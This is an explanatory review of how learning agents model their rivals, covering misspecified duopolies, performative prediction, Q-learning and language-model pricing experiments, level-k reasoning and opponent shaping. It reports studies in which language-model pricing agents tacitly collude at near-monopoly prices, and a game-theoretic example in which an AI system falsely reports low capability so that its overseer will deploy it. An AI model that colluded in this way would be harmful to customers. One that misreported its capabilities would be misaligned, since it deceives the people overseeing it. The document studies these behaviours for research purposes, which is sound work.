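An agent can do better with a wrong picture of the world than with a correct one when other agents respond to its behavior. Suppose firm 1 doesn't know that it has a rival, while firm 2 understands the market and always best responds. Firm 1 tries one output at a time and holds each long enough for firm 2 to adjust. Firm 2's responses make the price 60 − *q*/2 when firm 1 produces *q*. Firm 1 learns this relationship from its data and settles on an output of 60. It unknowingly becomes a Stackelberg leader and earns twice as much as firm 2.

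He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, people with different theories of the world meet at random, and theories spread when their holders earn more. The correct theory can lose ground to one whose holders think results depend only on their own strategy, unless people with the correct theory already earn a leader's payoff in every situation. He and Libgober design the mistaken theory to have this effect, so the result doesn't mean ignoring rivals usually helps. In problems with no other agents, correct theories do at least as well as mistaken ones in the long run, except when people can't tell from the data which theory is right.

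The advantage also depends on which rival the mistaken firm competes against. If two firms had each learned a slope of ½ from accommodating rivals and kept believing it when they competed against each other, each would produce 48 and earn 1,152.

A firm that knows about its rival can profit from a different mistake, misjudging the size of the market. Bischi and colleagues study firms that make this mistake and see the price but not each other's output. Suppose firm 1 thinks buyers will take twice as much at every price as they really will, while firm 2 is right about demand. The firms settle at outputs of 60 and 30, with a price of 30. Firm 1 concludes from this price that 180 units are on sale, so it thinks its rival sells 120. Its best response to that imagined output is 60, which again earns it the leader's profit. But when Bischi and colleagues used more complicated cost functions, misjudged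 demand could create additional resting points far from the only Nash equilibrium, with lower welfare.

### AI trained against a world that does not respond

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that mainstream AI development leaves other agents out on a much larger scale. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train and test AI systems on things that do not respond to them, such as a fixed body of text, a frozen reward model or a fixed set of test questions.
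2. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other programs adapt to it.
3. The system may therefore do worse in use than it did in training.
4. The harder it exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to change the behaviour behind them.
5. Greater capability does not solve this, because no system can fully predict how others will adapt, and an open society would not accept being steered by one that could.
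6. Interactions usually have several equilibria, some much worse than others. Reaching a good one requires the parties to take part in choosing it, which a system built to optimise against a fixed world is unlikely to do.

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean this process of choosing among equilibria, so they are not claiming that such a system would always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The output of the two firms stuck at 30 units each, for example, is cooperative in the ordinary sense, at their customers' expense, even though neither firm knows the other exists.

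The formal background is performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. If using a model *f* shifts the data to a distribution *D*(*f*), its performative risk is its average error on data from *D*(*f*) rather than on its training data. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In the duopoly, a firm that keeps re-optimising against its rival's latest response ends up at the stable output of 40, while the optimal output, which allows for the response, is 60.

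Trivedi and colleagues add several strategic actors and decisions over time. They call a system self-undermining if further training raises its performance against the old data but lowers its performance in use. Let *θ* measure how hard the system exploits past patterns. Then

change in performance from raising *θ* = direct gain + Σ (effect of another's behaviour on performance × change in that behaviour).

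A system provably undermines itself when it would gain if the others kept their behavior fixed, but they best respond to it, their responses change smoothly and hurt it, and they react strongly enough.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose a program trains on records of people who always cooperated, and let *θ* be the share of rounds in which it defects. Its training score is 3 + 2*θ*, so training pushes it towards constant defection. Suppose that the people it then meets come to defect as often as it does. Its average payoff in use is 3 − *θ* − *θ*², which falls from 3 to 1 as *θ* rises from 0 to 1. (These people copy the program and do not strictly best respond, but the calculation only needs them to react.)

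In the duopoly, a firm that trains against a rival fixed at 30 learns to produce 45 and expects to earn 2,025. In use, the rival moves to 37.5 and the firm earns 1,687.50, so it performs worse than in training. But training still helps the firm, since each step from 30 to 45 raises its profit in use, and the rival produces less as the firm produces more. The fourth premise therefore holds where others retaliate or evade, as spammers do with filters, and can fail where they yield.

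The strongest reply to the whole argument is that a capable system could model how others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues answer that large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, that people react to forecasts, and that there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to work through. People's reactions are less of an obstacle than this suggests. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can come true even if voters respond to it, as long as they respond smoothly. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if the forecast were 50 per cent, and would lose a fifth of a point for every point the forecast rises above 50. A forecast of 55 per cent would then produce a result of 54, but a forecast of about 54.2 per cent would be correct.

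The forecaster still has to know how voters react, and a new kind of AI system may have little evidence about that. There may also be several forecasts that would come true if published, and then the forecaster partly chooses the result. This supports the concern about who selects the equilibrium more than the claim that prediction must fail.

A system trained on fixed data can still represent other agents as responding to it. Human writing is full of people anticipating and outwitting one another, and a language model can learn to represent this even though the text never responds to the model. Trivedi and colleagues cite language models that retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games as evidence that capability alone is not enough. Kang's agents, however, sustained cooperation without further training when they planned against an opponent's whole strategy. Researchers therefore need to test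 how a system represents other agents rather than infer it from how the system was trained.

Trivedi and colleagues propose tests in which the other parties adapt to the system being tested, so that its score depends on their responses as well as its own behaviour. Designers of such tests must decide how far the other parties reason about the system, which may also be reasoning about them.

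## Experiments with pricing algorithms that do not model their rivals

Researchers have already tested pricing software in settings where every party adapts, by putting several learning programs in one simulated market. In these tests, programs that do not model their rivals often fail to reach the one-shot equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of a market in which firms set prices only once. Some very simple programs have settled on prices close to the monopoly level, and economists still disagree about why.

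### Two Q-learners in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work starts from. Two firms set prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the same moment in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

exp(8 − 4*p*₁) / [exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

units. Firm 2's formula is the same with the labels swapped. The cheaper firm sells more, but the other keeps some customers. In the one-shot equilibrium both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

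A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. It can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. Its table has a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and a column for each price it can charge now, which makes 3,375 entries. In every period the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row for last period's two prices.
2. It either charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or picks a price at random. Nearly all picks are random at first, and random picks slowly die out.
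3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest estimate in the next row).

Here *α* is the speed of learning (0.15 in the main experiment) and *δ* is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. Nobody instructs the programs to collude, and they can't communicate.

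Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − one-shot profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot profit).

Profit gain is measured on a scale where one-shot equilibrium pricing is zero and perfect collusion is 100 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

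They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, after which both programs set prices from their tables. When the price had been 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. Under the demand formula, a cut from 1.78 to 1.60 raises a firm's profit from 0.323 to 0.355 for one period. If both firms charge 1.55 in the next period, each earns only 0.254, so the first period of punishment alone loses the firm about twice what it gained from the cut. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

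These programs react to a rival's price without modelling the rival. The table treats the rival's last price in the same way as the program's own last price, or any other observed variable. No entry records the rival's objective, how it learns or what it will charge next. The rival's reactions affect the table's estimates only through the profits that follow. This can still produce behaviour that looks like foresight. After being forced to cut its price, a program often kept it low in the next period, although the rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues describe this as anticipating the punishment. The program can do this without a forecast, as long as its table records that low prices have earned the most after such a pair of prices.

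The one-shot equilibrium predicted the outcome fairly well in two variants. In one, programs with no memory of past prices made only small gains. In the other, programs gave little weight to future profits, and with *δ* at 0.35 the gain was 16 per cent, of which the coarse list of prices could account for up to 12 points. The programs did not model their rivals in either variant or in the main version, so the difference comes from memory and the weight given to future profits. In about half of the main sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the outcome was a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

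### Competing explanations of the high prices

Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, because prices can also be high when firms have failed to discover that cutting them would raise profits. They point to a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, whose Q-learners chose quantities in a Cournot market and produced less than the equilibrium amount. The shortfall was even larger when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future, and in that case punishment could not explain it.

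Correlated experiments can also lead to high prices, even when the algorithms keep no memory of the rival. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed this in 2021 with bandit algorithms, which balance trying new prices against charging the one that has done best so far. When demand had almost no noise, the firms' algorithms tended to test similar prices at the same time, and each firm underestimated how many customers a higher price would lose. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can arise even when firms experiment independently. Their prices can become correlated afterwards, when each firm charges whatever looks best on estimates that ignore its rival. (The formula for correlated experiments in the previous section gives the Cournot outcome at zero correlation, but it treats the correlation as fixed.) The result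 also held in simulations with unequal costs and differing products.

A third explanation is a statistical link between the learners. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study of Q-learning, Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that independent learners can become synchronised. For example, suppose two learners without memory play the prisoner's dilemma. Each keeps one estimate of the payoff from cooperating and one of the payoff from defecting, and always makes the move with the higher estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate it used halfway towards the payoff it received. Both start with estimates of 3 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting, and player 1 defects once by accident.

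| Round | Moves of 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 3.4 | 1.5, 1.8 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 3, 2.2 | 1.5, 1.4 |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2.2 | 2.25, 1.4 |

Both return to cooperating, though neither remembers the accident or means to punish it. Mutual defection lowered both agents' estimates for defecting at the same time, while their estimates for cooperating did not change. But if the estimates for defecting start at 2.5 instead of 1.8, the same accident leads to permanent defection.

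This link depends on each learner updating only its estimate for the move it made. If the learners also updated the other estimate, using what that move would have earned, defecting would soon look better, since it earns more whatever the other player does. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that updating all the estimates together prevents this kind of collusion, and simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes that support this. The link probably had little effect in the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, because their programs without memory priced almost competitively.

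Prices can also be high when neither firm threatens the other and each does well by its own standard. Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025). They considered a market in which one firm uses a learning rule that, in the long run, does at least as well as any fixed price would have. The other firm then picks any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing.

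Suppose one customer will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper of two firms that have no costs. Ordinary competition would drive the price to about zero. But suppose firm 2 instead picks a random price between 0 and 10 in every period, regardless of firm 1's price. A price of *p* then earns firm 1 an average of *p*(1 − *p*/10), so firm 1 learns to charge 5. The customer pays 5 half the time and 2.5 on average otherwise, or 3.75 overall. Firm 2 earns an average of 1.25 per period. It would earn almost nothing from a fixed price, because firm 1 would learn to undercut it.

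All of these mechanisms could operate in real markets, perhaps several in the same one. A forced price cut helps to tell them apart. If the rival responds and the cut loses money, punishment is at work. If the cut would have been profitable, at least one program has missed a chance to earn more.

### Slow training, chosen settings and failures to learn

The most obvious objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs learn too slowly. In the middle of the range of settings tested, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) accepts that such learning is impractical in a live market and assumes that firms would train their programs in simulation.

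Training in simulation is of limited help, because most of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The new pairs then recovered much of the loss and settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though with five-minute periods that could still take months.

A stronger reply is that better algorithms can learn to collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes programs that learn collusive best responses much faster in the same market, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, reports that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, also reached high prices sooner, though with slightly lower profits. But when it competed against an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the slower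 program.

The results also depend on the choice of settings. Exploration fades away in all 10,000 combinations, so they do not test programs that keep exploring. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites work in which Q-learners that keep exploring enough do not collude at all. It also cites evidence that collusion breaks down when programs move from the training environment to the market. Calvano and colleagues similarly found that when a firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent and price cuts were often profitable.

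Other critics think the programs have merely failed to learn. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, for example, attribute the seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration. This can't fully explain the prices in the main experiment, because programs that missed the best response usually lost less than 0.5 per cent of their profit by doing so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later replied to Asker and his co-authors in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They argue that the disagreement comes from how the programs explore, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

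It is uncertain how much these results matter outside the laboratory. The 2025 survey finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely, although *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software say their algorithms are self-learning.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same two-firm market for 300 periods. Each agent received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period.

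Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. P1 added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. P2 encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a firm usually sells more by undercutting a competitor. Prices were above the one-shot level with both prompts. With P2, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55 per cent. With P1, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated P1 in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43 per cent.

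The result doesn't carry over to every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the one-shot level in 76 per cent of runs with P1 but only 29 per cent with P2, and the average price with P2 was below that level. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Charging the agents expected damages brought P1 prices close to the one-shot level.

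Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four cheap models with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four firms competed for 200 periods, with a one-shot price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The prompt asked for long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. When all four firms used the same model, the last 50 periods looked like this:

| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
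|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano's score was negative because its prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, where too few customers were left, not because it competed hard. In four of the Gemini runs, prices also stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent had started. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave, but by the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 14 times as much.

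Mixing models made no significant difference on average, but results varied widely between mixtures. A mixture of two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 92 per cent of the possible gain, while a mixture with one firm of each model reached 2 per cent. A forecast based on how each model behaved among its own copies would have missed both results.

Language models can also restrict competition when they choose quantities. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms selling several goods divided the market between them without communicating. When the models have a chat channel, they may collude openly, as in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, where sellers agreed on minimum prices.

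### Whether the language models model their rivals

Some of these agents do seem to think about how a rival will react. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The resets also erased the agents' insights, but that alone would not make prices rise in one case and fall in the other, so the content of the plans probably matters.

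An agent models its rival if it expects retaliation because the rival wants to protect its profit. An agent could also expect a price war only because it has noticed that cuts tend to follow cuts, which is a fixed pattern of behaviour, and that doesn't quite count as modelling. The plans don't always show which of these an agent is doing, and an agent's stated reasons may differ from whatever produced its price.

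The models also differ. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of cases, and Gemini's and Claude's referred to cooperation or coordination about half the time. GPT-5 nano's notes almost never did. Its plans were mostly a rule for staying near the other prices, so it looks like a non-modelling agent. The others are harder to classify, so it would be a mistake to assume by default that language models do not model their rivals.

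Evidence that the language models punish price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learners. With P1, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude answered about half of new undercuts with a cut of their own during the first 30 periods, but only about a fifth after that. A firm that cut from the monopoly price to 1.50 while its three rivals kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Many of these high prices may therefore have lasted because no agent tried undercutting them.

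### Which baseline fits which market

The one-shot equilibrium is a reasonable forecast for learners that have no memory of past prices or care little about the future, provided they explore enough or learn what they would have earned at prices they did not charge. An equilibrium of the repeated game fits better for patient Q-learners that remember past prices. The repeated game has many equilibria, so an analyst has to simulate the programs to find out how high prices will go. If firms estimate demand without accounting for their rivals, the analyst needs a baseline that includes the correlation between the firms' prices.

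No single equilibrium fits the prices the language models set, because those prices depend on the model, the prompt and the other models in the market. The best available way to forecast them is to run the same combination of models and prompts. The one-shot equilibrium is still useful as the zero point for measuring profit gains.

The one-shot equilibrium can be badly wrong as the default outcome, meaning what happens without an agreement. Suppose two firms that set prices with patient Q-learners consider forming a cartel. If their programs already secure 85 per cent of the gain from collusion, an agreement would add only the remaining 15 per cent, rather than the whole gain that a comparison with the one-shot equilibrium suggests.

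## Adding reasoning about others one step at a time

Some of the language models that set prices seemed to expect their rivals to react. Researchers often model such expectations one step at a time, starting from an agent that doesn't reason about others. The forecast depends on the number of steps and, in some markets, just as much on how the starting agent behaves.

### Levels of reasoning

Level-*k* models begin with a level-0 agent, which is non-strategic and usually chooses at random. A level-1 agent plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Each agent above level 0 assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than it does.

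The usual example is a guessing game in which many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player chooses 33.3, a level-2 player chooses 22.2, and a level-*k* player chooses (2/3)ᵏ × 50. As *k* grows, the guesses shrink towards 0, which is the Nash equilibrium.

In the cognitive hierarchy variant, an agent expects to meet a mixture of all the levels below its own. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean *τ*, and each agent knows the relative shares of the lower ones. If *τ* is 1.5, a level-2 agent expects 40 per cent of the others to guess at random and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. It therefore expects an average guess of 40 and chooses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

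In the duopoly, each step halves the distance from equilibrium, as in Cournot's process of adjustment, so after a few steps it hardly matters what level 0 does. This stops being true as soon as there is a third firm. If each of *n* firms expects all its rivals to produce *q*, its best response is (120 − (*n* − 1)*q*)/2, which gives these outputs:

| Firms | Equilibrium | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
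|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 41.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 25.5 | 21.75 | 27.4 | 18.9 | 31.6 |

With three firms, the outputs alternate forever between two numbers determined by level 0. With four, each step takes the firms further from equilibrium, even though level 0 is only one unit away. After a few more steps, the outputs alternate between 0 and 60. R. D. Theocharis found the same pattern in 1960 for firms that adjust their outputs each period in Cournot's way. In these markets, therefore, more reasoning doesn't make up for a badly chosen level-0 agent.

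The cognitive hierarchy model dampens the cycle because each firm responds to an average over all lower levels. With three firms, *τ* at 1.5 and a level-0 output of 0, firms at levels 1 to 4 produce 60, 24, 27.7 and 28.3. Output at higher levels settles at about 28.5, not the equilibrium output of 30, because firms at every level still expect some rivals to produce nothing.

### What level-0 agents do

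Experimenters see a player's choice but not the starting point of the player's reasoning, so they usually assume one. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, assume that level-0 players guess 50 on average and calculate everyone else's level from there. This assumption affects the level a player is assigned, because a guess of 33.3 is one step from 50 but two steps from 75.

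Another problem appears in their data, which come from a two-player version of the guessing game. The lower number always wins in this version, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Only 11.9 per cent of students and 37.7 per cent of experts chose it. The level-*k* formula implies that a player who chooses 0 has reasoned through infinitely many steps, but the player may only have noticed that the lower number wins, without thinking about its opponent.

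Researchers can also estimate level-0 behaviour from data, as the computer scientists James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown did in 2014 using people's choices in earlier experiments. Their level-0 player still has no beliefs about others, but it favours actions with simple attractive features, such as a good worst-case payoff or a fair outcome. Their model predicted people's choices better than one whose level-0 player picks at random.

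Another approach is to design a game with an obvious starting point. In the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who ignores the other would naturally ask for 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20 again. These steps never converge either, so a forecast needs both a starting point and a number of steps.

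### How many steps language models take

Early chatbots could look like level-0 agents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played a three-player guessing game against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both models guessed 50, so any human guess below 50 would have won.

Later models guess much lower. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 versions of the game, collecting 50 answers from each model in each version. When the target was two thirds of the average, the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, while people in the original 1995 experiment averaged 36.73. Counting from 50, that is between two and seven steps for the models and less than one for people. In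 the two-player version, the models chose low numbers, but none explained that 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does.

The researchers told Dolan that the models behaved more strategically than people. The models did reason further, but reasoning further doesn't always lead to a better guess. Two thirds of the human average is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 would have done much better among those people than a guess of 3.

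Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate a model's ability to reason from its beliefs about its opponent. They first told eight models how many steps the opponent would take. Most could work out the best response even to fairly deep reasoners, and the errors in the guessing game were mainly arithmetical. They could also do it in an unfamiliar game with no story attached, so they weren't just recalling a famous example. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then named an opponent and left the number of steps to the model. Four of the eight most often chose these levels:

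| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 | Equilibrium |

Against a human, all eight models stopped between levels 2 and 4, and level 2 would have been about right against the people in the 1995 experiment. The models' choices, and not only their explanations, changed with the opponent, which is good evidence that they represent how an opponent reasons. Some models reasoned that a language model trained on human writing would probably go one step further than a human.

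The models were less impressive in the 11–20 game, where the equilibrium requires players to randomise. Several chose numbers that the equilibrium allows, but each kept picking the same one or two, and a higher randomness setting barely changed this. If a model always asked for 19, an opponent who knew this could ask for 18 and collect 38 shekels every time.

Researchers who want language models to stand in for people have a different problem. Trencsenyi and colleagues gave two Claude models increasingly detailed instructions, up to a full biography and a set of questions about what a person like that would do. With the most detailed instructions, the smaller model, Haiku 3.5, came within 0.02 of the average human level. The stronger Sonnet 3.7 moved further from human behaviour as the instructions became more detailed. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers are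 a poor guide to current models.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In a guessing game, a player is unsure only about what the others will choose. In longer interactions, agents may also be unsure about the world and watch one another for clues. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's interactive POMDP (2005) covers this case. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent can't see the true state of the world and acts on probabilities that it updates after each observation. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agents, including what they want and believe.

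A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-1 agents. After each observation, an agent that models others gives more weight to its models of the others that predicted the observation well. It also updates the beliefs inside each model, since the other agents have learned something too.

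Suppose the price will be either 120 minus total output or 100 minus total output, with equal probability. Firm 2 has a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time. Firm 1 hasn't seen the survey, but it models firm 2 as a level-0 firm that ignores its rival. Such a firm would prepare 58 units after good news and 52 after bad. When firm 1 sees 58 units in firm 2's warehouse, it infers that the news was good, raises its probability of strong demand from 50 to 80 per cent, and produces 29 units. If it had seen the 58 units but not considered why firm 2 prepared them, it would have produced 26.

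This kind of reasoning takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers ten models at each of three levels has to solve roughly a thousand ordinary POMDPs. At least one of the agent's models must also be close to the truth, a requirement much like the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's learners need.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, use a similar hierarchy for agents that disagree about which game they are playing. In their example, a human is deciding whether to deploy an AI system, which has a 10 per cent chance of being highly capable. The human can see how capable it is and wants to deploy it only if it reports this honestly. The system wrongly thinks that the human can't see its capabilities and wants to deploy it only if they are low. The reasoning starts at the bottom:

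1. The system thinks that the human expects honest reports. The level-0 agent is therefore a system that simply tells the truth.
2. In the system's picture, a human who expects honesty deploys any system that reports low capabilities.
3. The real system therefore always reports low capabilities.
4. The real human foresees this, compares the report with what she can see, and rejects a capable system that claims to be weak.

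The system expects the human to deploy it every time, but she rejects it in the one case in ten when it is capable. Further reasoning wouldn't have helped, because every step would have started from the same false belief about what the human can see. When agents disagree about the game, Foxabbott and colleagues prefer this method to Nash equilibrium, which can require one agent to expect another to act irrationally.

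### Learners that shape other learners

The same stepwise idea applies to agents that learn. Here the bottom agent is the naive learner, which adjusts its parameters *θ*₁ to raise its payoff *V*₁:

change in *θ*₁ = *δ* × ∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁,

where *δ* is the size of the step. The LOLA agents of Foerster and colleagues, which try to steer the other agent's next naive step, are one level up. If that step has size *η*, their rule has an extra term:

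*δη* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂).

The first bracket measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes. The second measures how agent 1's own parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. (With many parameters, the brackets are a vector and a matrix.) Researchers call influencing another agent's learning in this way opponent shaping.

In the duopoly, the parameters are the two outputs. Each extra unit from firm 2 reduces firm 1's revenue by *q*₁, so the first bracket is −*q*₁. Each extra unit from firm 1 reduces firm 2's gain from expanding by 1, so the second is −1. The added term is therefore *δηq*₁, which leads firm 1 to produce more than would maximize its immediate profit. If *η* is ½ and firm 2 is naive, the firms settle at 60 and 30, the leader and follower outputs. If both firms use LOLA, each produces 48 and earns 1,152, less than the 1,600 each would earn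 if both were naive.

LOLA does better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, and measured what each kind of learner earned per round:

| Learner | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

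An agent earned more with LOLA than with naive learning against every opponent in the table. In a simple grid game, the cooperative choice was to pick up coins of one's own colour, which agents collecting indiscriminately would do about 50 per cent of the time. LOLA agents did so 80 per cent of the time when they could see each other's parameters, but only about 60 per cent when they had to infer them from behaviour, so they kept only a modest part of the benefit.

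A LOLA agent assumes its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call such agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting in turn. A natural remedy is to add steps of reasoning. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order partner, and so on.

As with the firms, this works only when each step has a mild effect. Willi and colleagues measured the gap between the step each agent assumed its partner would take next and the step the partner would actually take. In one simple game, the gap fell from 0.08 at the first order to 0.000002 at the sixth when agents assumed small learning steps. When they assumed steps ten times as large, it grew from 128 to 131,072. Willi and colleagues then trained neural networks to find a pair of learning rules that were correct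 about each other, without starting from a naive learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents earned a nearly optimal total but, unlike most LOLA agents, did not learn tit-for-tat. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also drop the naive starting point and study agents that predict one another directly.

### From extortion to cooperation

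If LOLA's assumption about its partner is wrong, it is puzzling that LOLA agents cooperate at all. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. A learner that can shape a naive partner learns to extort it, which means rewarding the partner for cooperating while keeping most of the gain. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

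- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it alone cooperated
- 7/26 after it alone defected
- 0 after both defected

An extorter's partner does best by always cooperating, and then earns 1.91 a round while the extorter earns 3.73. But two extorters playing each other end up always defecting and earn 1 each, so either would gain by cooperating more.

Learning-aware agents therefore need both naive and learning-aware partners to learn to cooperate. Naive partners give them a reason to switch from constant defection to extortion, and learning-aware partners then give them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. In the experiments, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate in mixed groups, while groups of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. LOLA combines both incentives because it models its partner as a naive learner that starts with the partner's real parameters.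 If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles the partner. When Meulemans and colleagues made it look 20 steps ahead, the resemblance disappeared and LOLA agents tried to extort each other.

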